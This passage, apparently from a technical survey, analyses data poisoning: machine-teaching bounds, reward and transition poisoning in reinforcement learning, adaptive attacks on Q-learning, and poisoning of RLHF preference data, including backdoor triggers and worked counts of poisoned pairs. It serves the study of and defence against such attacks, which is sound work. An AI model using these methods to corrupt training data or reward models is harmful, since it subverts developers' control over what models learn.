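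### Brown and Niekum's algorithm

The teacher now has a finite list of half-spaces to remove, and each possible demonstration removes some of them. Finding the fewest demonstrations that remove them all is the set cover problem that Goldman and Kearns found in classical teaching. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the teacher's reward and the expected feature counts of every action.
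2. List the half-spaces and use linear programming to discard the redundant ones, which the others already imply.
3. Follow the policy from each starting state to generate candidate demonstrations, and record which half-spaces each one removes.
4. Repeatedly choose the demonstration that removes the most remaining half-spaces, until none are left.

The teacher never has to run the learner, whereas Mei and Zhu's attacker had to retrain it after every change to the data.

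Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/*e*)-approximation to the smallest teaching set. That ratio, about 63%, applies to a related problem in which the number of demonstrations is fixed and the teacher wants to remove as many half-spaces as possible. The greedy method's standard guarantee is weaker when the teacher must remove all of them. If no demonstration removes more than *d* of the listed half-spaces, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*d* times as large as the smallest one. This factor is 2.9 for *d* = 10.

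The guarantee also assumes that the learner treats every demonstration as error-free. Brown and Niekum prove that three common IRL methods do this in the limit of complete confidence in the demonstrator.

On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, SCOT chose an average of 17.2 state–action pairs. A learner trained on them took a wrong action in 0.7% of states, with a negligible loss of reward. An earlier method, which Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes published in 2012, chooses demonstrations that shrink the volume of the surviving weights. It stopped after an average of 8.5 pairs, and its learner took a wrong action in 18.6% of states. It also took almost three hours per grid, while SCOT took one second. The earlier method stopped too soon partly because a state can have two equally good actions. Once the teacher has demonstrated both, the surviving weights all lie on a plane, which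 has zero volume, even if most of the reward is still undetermined.

Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random grids, a learner that asked about the states where it was least sure of the action ended up doing no better than one that asked at random. A learner that asked about the states where its policy might lose the most reward did nearly as well as SCOT.

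Another experiment used a learner that assumes its teacher has chosen informative demonstrations, so it also learns from what the teacher leaves out. If no demonstrated path shows that black cells are better than orange ones, the learner infers that they aren't, because a good teacher would have shown such a path. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than an ordinary one. But a malicious teacher could mislead it more easily, by giving correct demonstrations and omitting the important ones.

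Brown and Niekum name poisoning as a possible use of their method but do not test it. SCOT would need little change to be used for an attack, because it takes the teacher's reward as an input and works the same way when that reward is harmful.

### Comparisons and new environments

The same half-spaces describe other kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with preference comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because a demonstration ranks one course of action above all its alternatives, whereas a comparison ranks it above only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, because demonstrations show only what is best and can't reveal which of two bad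 outcomes is worse.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not teach a reward that works in another. If the second environment offers trade-offs that never arise in the first, some reward agrees with all possible feedback from the first but ranks outcomes wrongly in the second. Their extension of SCOT therefore chooses environments first, then feedback within them. They tested it on 50 small grids that shared a reward, 10 of which they held out. The reward learned from the feedback it chose led to optimal behaviour on the held-out grids, while the reward learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not. An attacker who supplies the only feedback from a new environment can corrupt the reward there without contradicting any of the clean data.

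### Teaching a linear cloner

Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) solve the corresponding problem for behaviour cloning in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*. They assume the target is realizable, meaning that some weight vector gives the target action a strictly higher score than any other action in every state. The teacher has to eliminate every weight vector that gets any state wrong. This is a set cover problem with infinitely many objects, because there are infinitely many such vectors.

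To make the problem finite, Bharti and colleagues work with feature differences instead of weights. The target policy's feature differences span a cone, and every vector in the cone is a sum of positive multiples of the vectors along its edges, called extreme rays. A weight vector that has a positive product with every edge therefore has a positive product with everything in the cone. So the teacher succeeds exactly when the demonstrations include a feature difference on every extreme ray. A series of linear programs finds these rays quickly, and the teacher then has to cover them with as few states as possible.

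This last step makes finding the smallest teaching set NP-hard, which Bharti and colleagues show by rewriting any set cover problem as a cloning problem with three features. With two features the problem is easy, because a flat cone has only two edges. They therefore use the greedy method and give its worst-case factor as log(|*A*| − 1) for |*A*| actions. This cannot be exact, since it is zero for two actions. The standard factor is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(|*A*| − 1), which gives 1 for two actions and 1.83 for four. With two actions, each state covers at most one ray, so the greedy method finds a smallest set.

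Their first example is a game with six slots, each of which is empty or holds one of four types of diamond. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, and two demonstrations teach the rule for all of them. The learner's features are the slot number, with weight *w*₁, and the number of edges, with weight *w*₂. A board with a tie, on which the teacher picks the right-hand diamond, shows that *w*₁ > 0. On the second board, the teacher picks slot 1 over a diamond in slot 6 that has one edge fewer, which shows that *w*₂ > 5*w*₁. One extra edge then outweighs the greatest possible difference in position, so these two inequalities determine the correct choice on every other board.

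The second example, the "polygon tower", has far fewer states but needs more demonstrations. Its states are the numbers from 2 to *n*, and each state covers all the rays that its divisors cover. The teacher must show every number that has no larger multiple in the range. These numbers make up the upper half of the range, so for *n* = 44 the teacher must show 22 of the 43 states. The greedy method found a smallest set for all 12 values of *n* that Bharti and colleagues tried. The number of demonstrations a teacher needs depends on the number of extreme rays and how the states share them, so having many states does not by itself provide protection.

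### Harmful targets can be as easy to teach

A cloner with two features might face five states, each with two actions. Under the good policy, the feature differences between the chosen and rejected actions point at −60°, −20°, 0°, 30° and 70°. Each demonstration leaves only the weight vectors within 90° of its feature difference, because two vectors have a positive dot product only when the angle between them is less than 90°. Reversing a choice turns its feature difference by 180°.

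| Target | Weight directions that fit | Smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy | −20° to 30° | the −60° and 70° states |
| Only the 70° choice reversed | −60° to −20° | the 30° state and the reversed 70° state |
| Only the 0° choice reversed | none | none exists |
| The 0°, 30° and 70° choices reversed | −110° to −90° | the −20° state and the reversed 0° state |

Teaching the good policy takes two demonstrations, because the one at the −60° state rules out weight directions above 30° and the one at the 70° state rules out those below −20°. An attacker who wants to reverse only the choice at 70° also needs two, one of which is a correct demonstration of the good policy. Every policy this learner can represent takes exactly two demonstrations, because each corresponds to a wedge of weight directions with two sides.

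The attacker cannot reverse only the 0° choice, however many demonstrations they use. The feature difference at 0° lies between those at −20° and 30°, so any weights that get those two states right also get the 0° state right. To reverse the 0° choice, the attacker has to reverse at least two others, which makes the damage easier to notice. The learner can represent only 10 of the 32 possible policies in this example. Lu and colleagues point out that learners that minimise a loss can also have targets that no training set produces.

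This protection weakens as the learner becomes more flexible. If the five feature differences were linearly independent, which takes at least five features, the learner could represent all 32 policies and the attacker could reverse any single choice. But the learner would also stop generalising between the states, so teaching any complete policy, good or bad, would take all five demonstrations. Large neural networks are flexible enough that developers can't rely on the model class to exclude a harmful policy.

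### When clean demonstrations contradict the attacker

So far the teacher has supplied all the data. Suppose instead that the clean data contain each of the five good choices 100 times, and that an attacker wants to reverse the 70° choice but can only add demonstrations.

A cloner that requires strict consistency cannot learn anything from this mixture, because after a single false demonstration at 70°, no weights fit all the data (the version space is empty). The attacker has prevented learning without teaching the target.

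The result is different for an IRL learner whose reward must be consistent with every demonstration, because its inequalities permit ties. If the same five directions are differences in expected feature counts, the weights at exactly −20° still fit all the demonstrations and make the two actions in the 70° state equally good. Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy chooses at random between equally good actions. After one false demonstration, such a policy would take the wrong action in this state half the time, however many true demonstrations there were. The same method fails at 0°, where only a reward of zero everywhere would fit.

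If the learner instead minimises the number of errors, an attacker who wants to reverse the 70° choice has to outnumber its 100 clean demonstrations, as in the threshold example, and so needs 101 false ones. Reversing the 0° choice takes 301, because the closest policy the learner can represent contradicts three sets of 100 clean demonstrations. The limits of the policy class roughly triple the number of false demonstrations needed here and force two extra reversals.

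Many cloners, including language models, learn probabilities instead of a single best action. With logistic loss and no penalty on large weights, the learner in this example approaches the actual frequencies in the 70° state, so five false demonstrations against 100 true ones would make it take the wrong action about 4.8% of the time. An attacker who needs only an occasional failure therefore needs far less than a majority of the demonstrations. Bayesian IRL has a parameter for how much the learner trusts the demonstrator. Complete trust gives the strict learner described above. With less trust, a false demonstration makes the rewards that contradict it less likely but doesn't rule them out.

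The two-demonstration teaching set can still be useful when there are clean data. Lu and colleagues cite a result that, for many binary classifiers, two distinct poison examples are often enough to produce any model that poisoning can produce, provided the attacker repeats them. The geometry determines which examples the attacker needs, and the clean data determine how many copies. Repetition also makes the poison easier for a filter to find.

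Clean data hinder an attack only where they conflict with the target policy, as the lower bound from Suya and colleagues implies. If the clean data in the five-state example cover only the −20°, 0° and 30° states, one false demonstration at 70° is enough for both the strict cloner and the one that counts errors. It contradicts none of the clean demonstrations, and the one at 30° supplies the other half of the attacker's teaching set.

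A backdoor exploits a gap of this kind, because clean data rarely contain the trigger. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested one on a neural network that learned to drive in a simulated car race. They added a small patch of pixels to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, about 2.3% of the dataset, and left every action unchanged. When the patch was present, the poisoned policy accelerated in 96% of images, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policy's average score was 839, compared with 841 for the clean policy.

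Bharti and colleagues require a teaching set to exclude every rival to the chosen policy. By that standard, these poisoned demonstrations would teach a linear cloner nothing new, because accelerating was already the right action in those images and weights that ignore the patch fit them too. But a learner that minimises loss can reduce it further by giving weight to the patch, since the patch always appears with the same action. The attacker doesn't have to exclude the good policies if training tends to produce a bad one among those that fit, so the size of the smallest teaching set can overstate how many poisoned demonstrations an attack needs.

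## Theory: attackers who adapt to the learner's progress

The attackers discussed so far prepare all their poisoned data before training begins. Some learners keep training on new data for weeks or months, and a contributor can see how they change. In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses each piece of data after seeing the learner's current state.

### Teaching as a control problem

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats such attacks as a problem in control theory, which studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, by choosing its inputs. Here the system is the learner. Its state at time *t* is its parameters $w_t$, the input is the next training item $u_t$, and the learner's update rule determines the next state. For a learner that takes one gradient step per item, with learning rate η and loss ℓ, the rule is

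$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla\ell(w_t,u_t)$$

The attacker chooses the items to minimise

$$g_T(w_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g_t(w_t,u_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the effort at step *t* and $g_T$ is the penalty for ending up far from the target. If the learner trains once on a whole dataset, there is only one step, and this becomes the two-level problem that Mei and Zhu solved.

When an attack takes more than one step, timing matters. Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate, starting at 0, and moves it halfway towards each new number. The clean numbers are all 0, and the attacker can replace the next two to bring the estimate to 1. The first replacement has a final weight of ¼ and the second a weight of ½, because the second update halves the weight of the first. If effort is measured as the sum of the squared changes, replacing only the second number requires a 2, for an effort of 4. The plan with the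 least effort is 0.8 followed by 1.6, for an effort of 3.2.

This attacker could work out both numbers in advance, so watching the learner would add nothing. Watching helps only when the attacker can't predict something, such as the clean data still to come or the learner's random choices. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard study the case of unpredictable clean data in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Their attacker knows the update rule and sees the current model and the next item, but not later items or the distribution they come from. At each step it estimates that distribution from the data so far, plans several changes and makes only the first.

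They prove that the extra cost of not knowing the distribution is at most $\gamma C e/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $e$ is the total error in the estimated distribution, $C$ is the highest possible cost of one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the data come from a finite set, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items seen. The bound is loose at first. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C = 1$, it equals $90e$, but no attack can cost more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only once $e$ is below about 0.11.

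Zhu acknowledges that the control view does not by itself produce efficient attacks, because real learners usually have complicated update rules that the attacker may not fully know. The strongest results are for simpler learners whose data consist of rewards.

### Changing the rewards in a fixed record

A reinforcement learner tries to find the policy that earns the most reward. Many of them estimate a Q-value for each action *a* in each state *s*, which is the immediate reward *R*(*s*, *a*) plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

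$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over the possible next states *s*′, each weighted by its transition probability, the chance that the action leads to it. In reward poisoning, the attacker changes the rewards that the learner receives.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a fixed dataset and then computes the best policy. The attacker can change only the rewards, and wants the target action in every state to have a higher Q-value than any other action by a chosen margin. Meeting this requirement makes the target policy optimal, so the maximum in the Bellman equation is the Q-value of the target action. All the constraints are then linear and the problem is convex, so the attacker can find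 the best attack.

This attack can produce any policy in a learner that keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. For example, the attacker can give every target action a reward of (1 − γ) times the margin and every other action a reward of −γ times the margin.

Their smallest example has two states. Staying put earns 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the learner always to move, with a margin of 1. The best attack swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. If the data contain one record of each action in each state, this changes four rewards by 1 each. The attacker's effort, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 2.

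Ma and colleagues also bound the effort before solving the problem. Let *G* be the largest amount, in any state, by which the target action falls short of the best alternative plus the margin. With *T* records in total and at least *n* for every state and action,

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,G\sqrt{n}\ \le\ \text{effort}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,G\sqrt{T}$$

In the two-state example, *G* is 2 and the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. Both bounds grow with the amount of clean data because the attacker has to change average rewards. If the record contained each action 100 times, the attacker would have to change 400 rewards by 1 each or, if nothing limits the size of a change, four rewards by 100 each.

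In one of their simulations, a vehicle learned from 400 records to drive to one point. The attacker diverted it to another with an effort of 0.73, while the original rewards had a size of 112.94 on the same measure. This learner assumes a quadratic loss, so it can learn only policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss. As with the linear cloner, this restriction puts some targets out of the attacker's reach. Wang (2025), in *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports necessary and sufficient conditions for a successful attack to be possible against learners whose rewards are linear in known features.

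### Changing where actions lead

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, allow the attacker to change either the rewards or the transition probabilities. Their learner maximises its average reward per step, without discounting. They prove that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, to ensure that it is optimal. With 10 states and four actions, there are more than a million policies but only 30 neighbours.

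The effort depends on how much better each neighbour is. For the neighbour that takes action *a* in state *s*, let

$$\chi(s,a)=\max\Big\{\frac{\rho_{\text{neighbour}}-\rho_{\text{target}}+m}{\mu(s)},\,0\Big\}$$

where ρ is a policy's average reward, *m* is the margin and μ(*s*) is the share of time that the neighbour spends in *s*. Lowering the reward of every non-target action by its χ always succeeds. For example, if a neighbour earns 0.2 more per step and spends a tenth of its time in *s*, a margin of 0.1 requires a reduction of 3.

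The largest reward change in the best attack lies between α/2 times the largest χ and the largest χ itself. The coefficient α measures how much the possible next states overlap when the learner starts from different states or takes different actions. This coefficient is 0.1 in the four-state environment that Rakhsha and colleagues simulated, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 20.

Changing transitions does not always work. If every state and action earns the same reward, for instance, no change in transitions can make one policy better than another. The transition attack redirects non-target actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy. The share of an action's transitions it must redirect is the drop in value needed divided by the largest drop that redirection can produce. The attack is certain to work if this share is at most one for every action that needs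 changing. In the simulation, reward attacks succeeded at every margin tested, but transition attacks were impossible for margins above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to discounted rewards and to attackers who change both rewards and transitions. The combined attack redirects transitions for as long as this lowers an action's value more per unit of effort than lowering rewards would, then lowers rewards to make up the rest.

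If the learner is still exploring, the attacker should not change the rewards for the target actions. In the two-state example, the attacker could keep the reward for moving at 0 and lower the reward for staying from 1 to −1. On the fixed record, this takes more effort than swapping the rewards, about 2.8 instead of 2. But it requires no further changes once the learner always moves, whereas swapping requires a change at every step for as long as the learner trains.

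Rakhsha and colleagues show that a learner's regret, the reward it loses while learning, bounds the number of steps on which it departs from the target policy. If regret grows with the square root of time, the attacker's average effort per step falls towards zero. A learner that finds the best policy quickly is therefore easy to mislead, and the attacker doesn't need to know its algorithm. This attack is online but not adaptive, because it replaces the real rewards with a fixed set of false ones.

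### How large the reward changes must be

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, compare adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of Q-values and updates one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)$$

In this formula α is the learning rate, *r* is the true reward and δ is the attacker's change to it, which can be at most Δ in either direction. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes picks one at random. The attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, sees the whole Q-table, and wants to minimise the number of steps on which the table does not match the target policy.

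A change of Δ at every step adds up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the learning rate decays suitably and the learner keeps trying every action in every state, its Q-values eventually stay within this distance of the true ones. The attacker can raise one action's Q-value and lower another's by this much, so it can close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If Δ is too small to close the gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, the learner ends up with the correct policy whatever the attacker does.

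The running example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move loses 0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, with γ = 0.9. Always moving right is worth 0.385, 0.539, 0.71 and 0.9 in the four states before the goal, from left to right. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should keep walking into the wall. Hitting the wall once and then heading for the goal is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385 = 0.247, so the attacker has to overcome a gap of 0.139 between this and moving right immediately.

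| Threshold for Δ | Result | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × smallest gap in any state | Below it, the learner ends up with the correct policy | 0.0069 |
| Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × largest gap the target must overcome | Below it, no attack can enforce the target for good | 0.0069 |
| Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the same gap | Above it, a non-adaptive attack succeeds | 0.132 |
| Δ₄, with no general formula | Above it, the fast adaptive attack works without restriction | 1, found by simulation |

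The non-adaptive attack behind Δ₃ raises the Q-values of the target actions and lowers those of the others until their order reverses. Each reward has to change by up to 1 + γ times the change in Q-value, because the value of the next state changes too. When γ is 0.9, Δ₃ is 19 times Δ₂, and the proofs do not establish what happens at limits between the two. In the experiments, attacks succeeded with a limit of 0.1, which is below Δ₃, so a limit of Δ₃ is sufficient but not necessary.

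Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action in each state is far better than the others. But this protection is weak for a learner that plans far ahead, because the change the attacker needs to make per step is proportional to 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the attacker can close a gap of 1 with changes of 0.005 per step, if it can make them at every step.

### Why watching the learner saves time

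A non-adaptive attack gives the learner the same false rewards throughout. In the example, these rewards teach the learner to move right in every state except the leftmost, the only state where it still has something to learn. The learner starts next to the goal, returns to its starting state each time it reaches the goal, and explores on 10% of steps, so once it has learned to move right, it moves left only 5% of the time.

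The learner takes 20 steps on average to move one state to the left. From there, it fails 19 times on average before it reaches the next state, and each failure sends it back a state, so this stage takes 20 + 19 × 20 = 400 steps. The last stage takes 20 + 19 × 400 = 7,620 steps, which brings the total to 8,040. Each additional state multiplies the total by about 19. When Zhang and colleagues ran their non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2, the learner disagreed with the target on 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps on average.

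The adaptive attacker changes what it teaches as the learner progresses. It first rewards moves to the left until the learner reaches the leftmost state, where it teaches the learner to walk into the wall. It then teaches the desired action in the next state to the right, and so on back to the start. The learner never has to revisit a state it has already learned. In general, the attack works on one target state at a time, starting with the farthest. Whenever the learner acts, the attacker changes the reward just enough to rank the desired action highest in the learner's table, or an undesired action below it.

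Zhang and colleagues bound the expected number of steps on which the learner disagrees with the target by

$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{k}D$$

where *k* is the number of target states, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is the maximum episode length, ε is the exploration rate and *D* is the longest expected travel time between two states by the quickest route. The first term covers the teaching and the second the travel. In grid-like environments with short episodes, the total is polynomial in the number of states if *k* grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

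That condition excludes their own example, where every state before the goal is a target. With *k* = 4, the factor (|*A*|/ε)<sup>*k*</sup> alone is 160,000, but the attack took an average of 30.4 steps with a limit of 1. The case against non-adaptive attacks is also incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues do not prove that such attacks are always slow. They prove an exponential upper bound for one such attack and show that exploration is exponentially slow in the chain.

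The evidence that adaptive attacks are faster is therefore partly experimental. With a limit of 2, as the chain grew from 3 to 12 states, the number of steps grew exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack found and linearly for the adaptive ones. On the five-state chain, this advantage disappeared when the limit was lowered to 0.1.

They also trained a second reinforcement learner to choose the reward changes. Trained from scratch, it never enforced all the target actions in any of four test tasks. When it started from the hand-built adaptive attack, it reduced the time to 13 steps on the five-state chain and from about 1,000 steps to about 500 in one task on a 100-cell grid. The attacker also disrupted a small neural network that balanced a pole on a cart, but all the network's layers except the last were frozen.

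These learners were unusually easy to steer because their learning rate was 0.9. To reverse the order of two actions in one update, the attacker must change the reward by the gap between them divided by the learning rate. For the gap of 0.139, the change is about 0.15 at a learning rate of 0.9 but 13.9 at a rate of 0.01. As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting the attacker's control over the learner, and a low learning rate does this.

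### Repeated rounds of preference training

In repeated rounds of RLHF, developers sample new answers from the current model, have annotators compare them, and train the model further. A malicious annotator can therefore follow the model's progress, but has far less power than the attacker in the theory.

| | Attacker in Zhang and colleagues | Malicious annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The environment and every Q-value | A sample of the model's answers |
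| Changes | Any reward, by up to Δ | The labels on their own share of the pairs |
| Other teachers | None | Annotators whose labels may contradict the attack |
| Learner updates | After every step | After a batch of labels |

An annotator can label only the answers that the model produces, so a very rare kind of answer is like the leftmost state in the chain. By analogy, the annotator could first favour answers slightly closer to the target, wait for the next model, and then favour more extreme ones. Each step left in the chain moves the learner closer to the leftmost state, but with separate prompts the approach works only if training on mildly bad answers also makes worse ones more likely. The proof by Zhang and colleagues does not cover this effect, because their learner's table has a separate entry for each state and action. An annotator or user who can write the prompts may not need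 intermediate steps at all, since a prompt can take the model straight to the target situation.

The effect of a label is also more limited than that of a reward. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a simplified, log-linear form of DPO on a fixed dataset. They prove that flipping a given label shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever the current policy is. If the same holds in each round, an attacker gains nothing by waiting to flip a particular pair, and any advantage from watching the learner has to come from choosing among the new pairs.

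*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a proven attack on online comparisons, but the attack does not adapt to the learner's progress. The learner compares each new sequence of actions with a fixed reference and estimates the sequence's reward from the results. The attacker intercepts each comparison, leaves it unchanged if the new sequence follows the target policy, and otherwise redraws the result as if the sequence had the minimum reward of zero. Under these false rewards, no policy is better than the target, and a suitable learner ends up with a policy that is close to optimal. If the target's true reward is zero, it only ties with the alternatives.

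This attack needs more access than one annotator has. Suppose the reference has a reward of 1 and an unwanted sequence has a reward of 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the unwanted sequence should win 88% of comparisons. The attacker needs to lower that to 27%, which means reversing at least 61 of every 100 labels. The attacker must also know the true reward of the reference.

Research on this setting is recent. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists eight earlier studies of attacks on fixed preference data and one on online RLHF, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief* reports an experiment on a related process, in which several parties train language models together by reinforcement learning and share their completions. Malicious completions made honest participants' models produce arbitrary tokens after as few as 20 iterations.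 This is direct evidence that poison can spread quickly through repeated training, but the attackers supplied whole responses instead of preference labels.

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who flips at most *C* labels over *K* episodes, with one comparison per episode. They prove a bound on total regret for a learner designed to resist such flips, assuming linear rewards and known transitions. One part of the bound grows with the square root of *K* even without an attack, and the other grows in proportion to *C*. If *C* is fixed, the average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the labels, *C* grows along with *K*, and the bound no longer guarantees that the damage will fade.

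## Theory: how many comparisons or flipped labels an attack needs

An attacker can corrupt a fixed set of preference pairs by adding new pairs or by flipping the labels of existing ones. Someone who contributes to a public dataset can add pairs, while an annotator can usually only choose labels. For a linear reward model, the number of pairs an attacker must add and the number of labels they must flip both follow from the zero-gradient condition that also gives the teaching dimension of logistic regression.

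### Adding pairs to reach a target policy

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how few preference pairs an attacker must add to bring an RLHF or DPO learner close to a chosen policy:

$$\min_{D}\ |D|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \big\|\pi^*-L(D_c\cup D)\big\|_1\le\varepsilon$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D$ is the set of added pairs, $L(\cdot)$ is the policy the learner ends up with, and π\* is the target policy. The distance sums the differences in probability over all responses, weighting common prompts more heavily. The permitted error is ε.

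The reward is linear, so *r*(*x*, *y*) = ω · φ(*x*, *y*), where φ(*x*, *y*) is a fixed feature vector with norm at most 1 and ω is a vector of weights. The policies are log-linear, so the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Such a policy roughly resembles a language model in which only the last layer is trained.

The attacker knows the clean data, the reference policy and the training procedure. Nika and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that the attacker can find a pair of responses with any feature difference it wants. With real text, it would have to take one response and search for another whose features differ by nearly the right amount in thousands of dimensions. An attacker without this ability needs at least as many pairs, so lower bounds on the number of pairs still hold for it, but upper bounds may not.

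### The most that one pair can contribute

Let *d* be the feature difference of a pair, meaning the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is log(1 + e<sup>−ω·d</sup>), so the pair pulls the weights in the direction *d* with a strength of 1/(1 + e<sup>ω·d</sup>). This strength is close to 1 if the weights rank the pair against its label, and close to 0 if they agree with the label by a wide margin. A penalty of λ‖ω‖²/2 pulls the weights back towards zero. Training stops where the pulls cancel, so the attacker reaches the target weights ω exactly when

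$$\sum_{\text{added}}\frac{d}{1+e^{\omega\cdot d}}\;=\;\lambda\omega-\sum_{\text{clean}}\frac{d}{1+e^{\omega\cdot d}}\;=\;g$$

The vector *g* is the pull that the attacker has to supply. Multiplying both sides by ω, and writing *t* = ω · *d* for the reward difference that the target weights give a pair, leaves a single equation between numbers:

$$\sum_{\text{added}}\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}\;=\;\lambda\|\omega\|^2-\sum_{\text{clean}}\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}$$

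Each added pair contributes at most 0.2785 to the left side, because that is the maximum of *t*/(1 + e<sup>t</sup>). The attacker therefore needs at least as many pairs as the right side divided by 0.2785.

Without clean data, the attacker needs λ‖ω‖²/0.2785 pairs, rounded up. Liu and Zhu derived this formula for logistic regression, and Nika and colleagues build on it. With λ = 1 and ‖ω‖ = 2, it gives 14.4, so the attacker needs 15 pairs. These can be 15 copies of one pair whose feature difference points along ω and has length 0.485. At ω, the gradient of their total loss has length 15 × 0.485/(1 + e<sup>0.97</sup>) = 2, which cancels the gradient of the penalty.

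The count is proportional to λ. A real reward model may have a very different λ, and a short training run can keep the weights small without any penalty, so 15 is not a forecast for real systems. The example is more useful for showing what happens when clean data are present.

### Unopposed and opposed targets

As with demonstrations, clean data hinder an attack only where they conflict with the target. The following examples follow directly from the equations above but are not from Nika and colleagues.

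Suppose one feature measures how strongly a response recommends a certain brand, and the two responses in each clean pair never differ in it. The attacker wants to give this feature a weight of 2 and keep every other weight at the value learned from the clean data. The new weight does not change the reward difference within any clean pair, so the clean pairs' effect on the other weights still balances the penalty on those weights. The attacker only has to overcome the penalty on the brand weight, which takes 15 pairs whether there are a thousand clean pairs or a million.

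Now suppose the data include 1,000 clean pairs whose responses differ by one unit in the brand feature, and the annotators always preferred the response with less promotion. At the target weight of 2, each of these pairs has *t* = −2 and adds 2/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) = 1.76 to the right side of the equation. The right side then totals 1,766, so the attacker needs about 6,340 pairs. With 10,000 such clean pairs, the attacker needs about 63,300.

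This contrast matters when a poison budget is stated as a percentage. For an opposed target, the attacker needs a certain share of the data, so a larger clean dataset makes the attack harder. An unopposed target requires a certain number of pairs, and adding more clean data of the same kind doesn't change that number. Backdoors are close to the unopposed case, which may help explain why some experiments on language models find that attacks need nearly the same number of poisoned examples across datasets of very different sizes. Most real targets probably lie between these extremes, since a neural network's features overlap and clean pairs unrelated to a brand may still constrain its weight somewhat.

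The count for an opposed target also depends on how far the attacker wants to move the weight. Suppose the annotators prefer less promotion in 750 of the 1,000 pairs and more in the other 250. Clean training then gives the feature a weight of about −1.1. The table shows how many pairs the attacker must add to reach various weights if λ = 1 and feature differences are at most 2, the largest possible when every feature vector has length at most 1.

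| Target weight | Meaning | Pairs to add |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Promotion counts against a response, but less than before | 87 |
| 0 | Promotion makes no difference | 250 |
| 0.5 | Promotion counts slightly in favour | 694 |
| 1.1 | The clean preference reversed | 1,977 |
| 2 | Promotion counts strongly in favour | 4,545 |

The last few steps take many more added pairs because each pair has less effect on the weight once the model ranks it as labeled. At a target weight of −0.5, the model still ranks the added pairs against their labels, so each one pulls hard on the weight. At a weight of 2, it ranks them as labeled and each pulls only weakly, while the clean pairs that it now ranks wrongly pull back at almost full strength. Reversing a preference therefore takes many more added pairs than weakening it.

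For the target of −0.5, the right side of the equation is negative, so the limit of 0.2785 per pair no longer applies. Nika and colleagues take the absolute value of the right side and still divide by 0.2785, which gives 229 pairs when 87 are enough. Their count is therefore not always the minimum.

### Which way the added pairs should point

Multiplying by ω gives the right number of pairs, but the original condition is an equation between vectors, so the added pairs must together supply *g* in both direction and magnitude.

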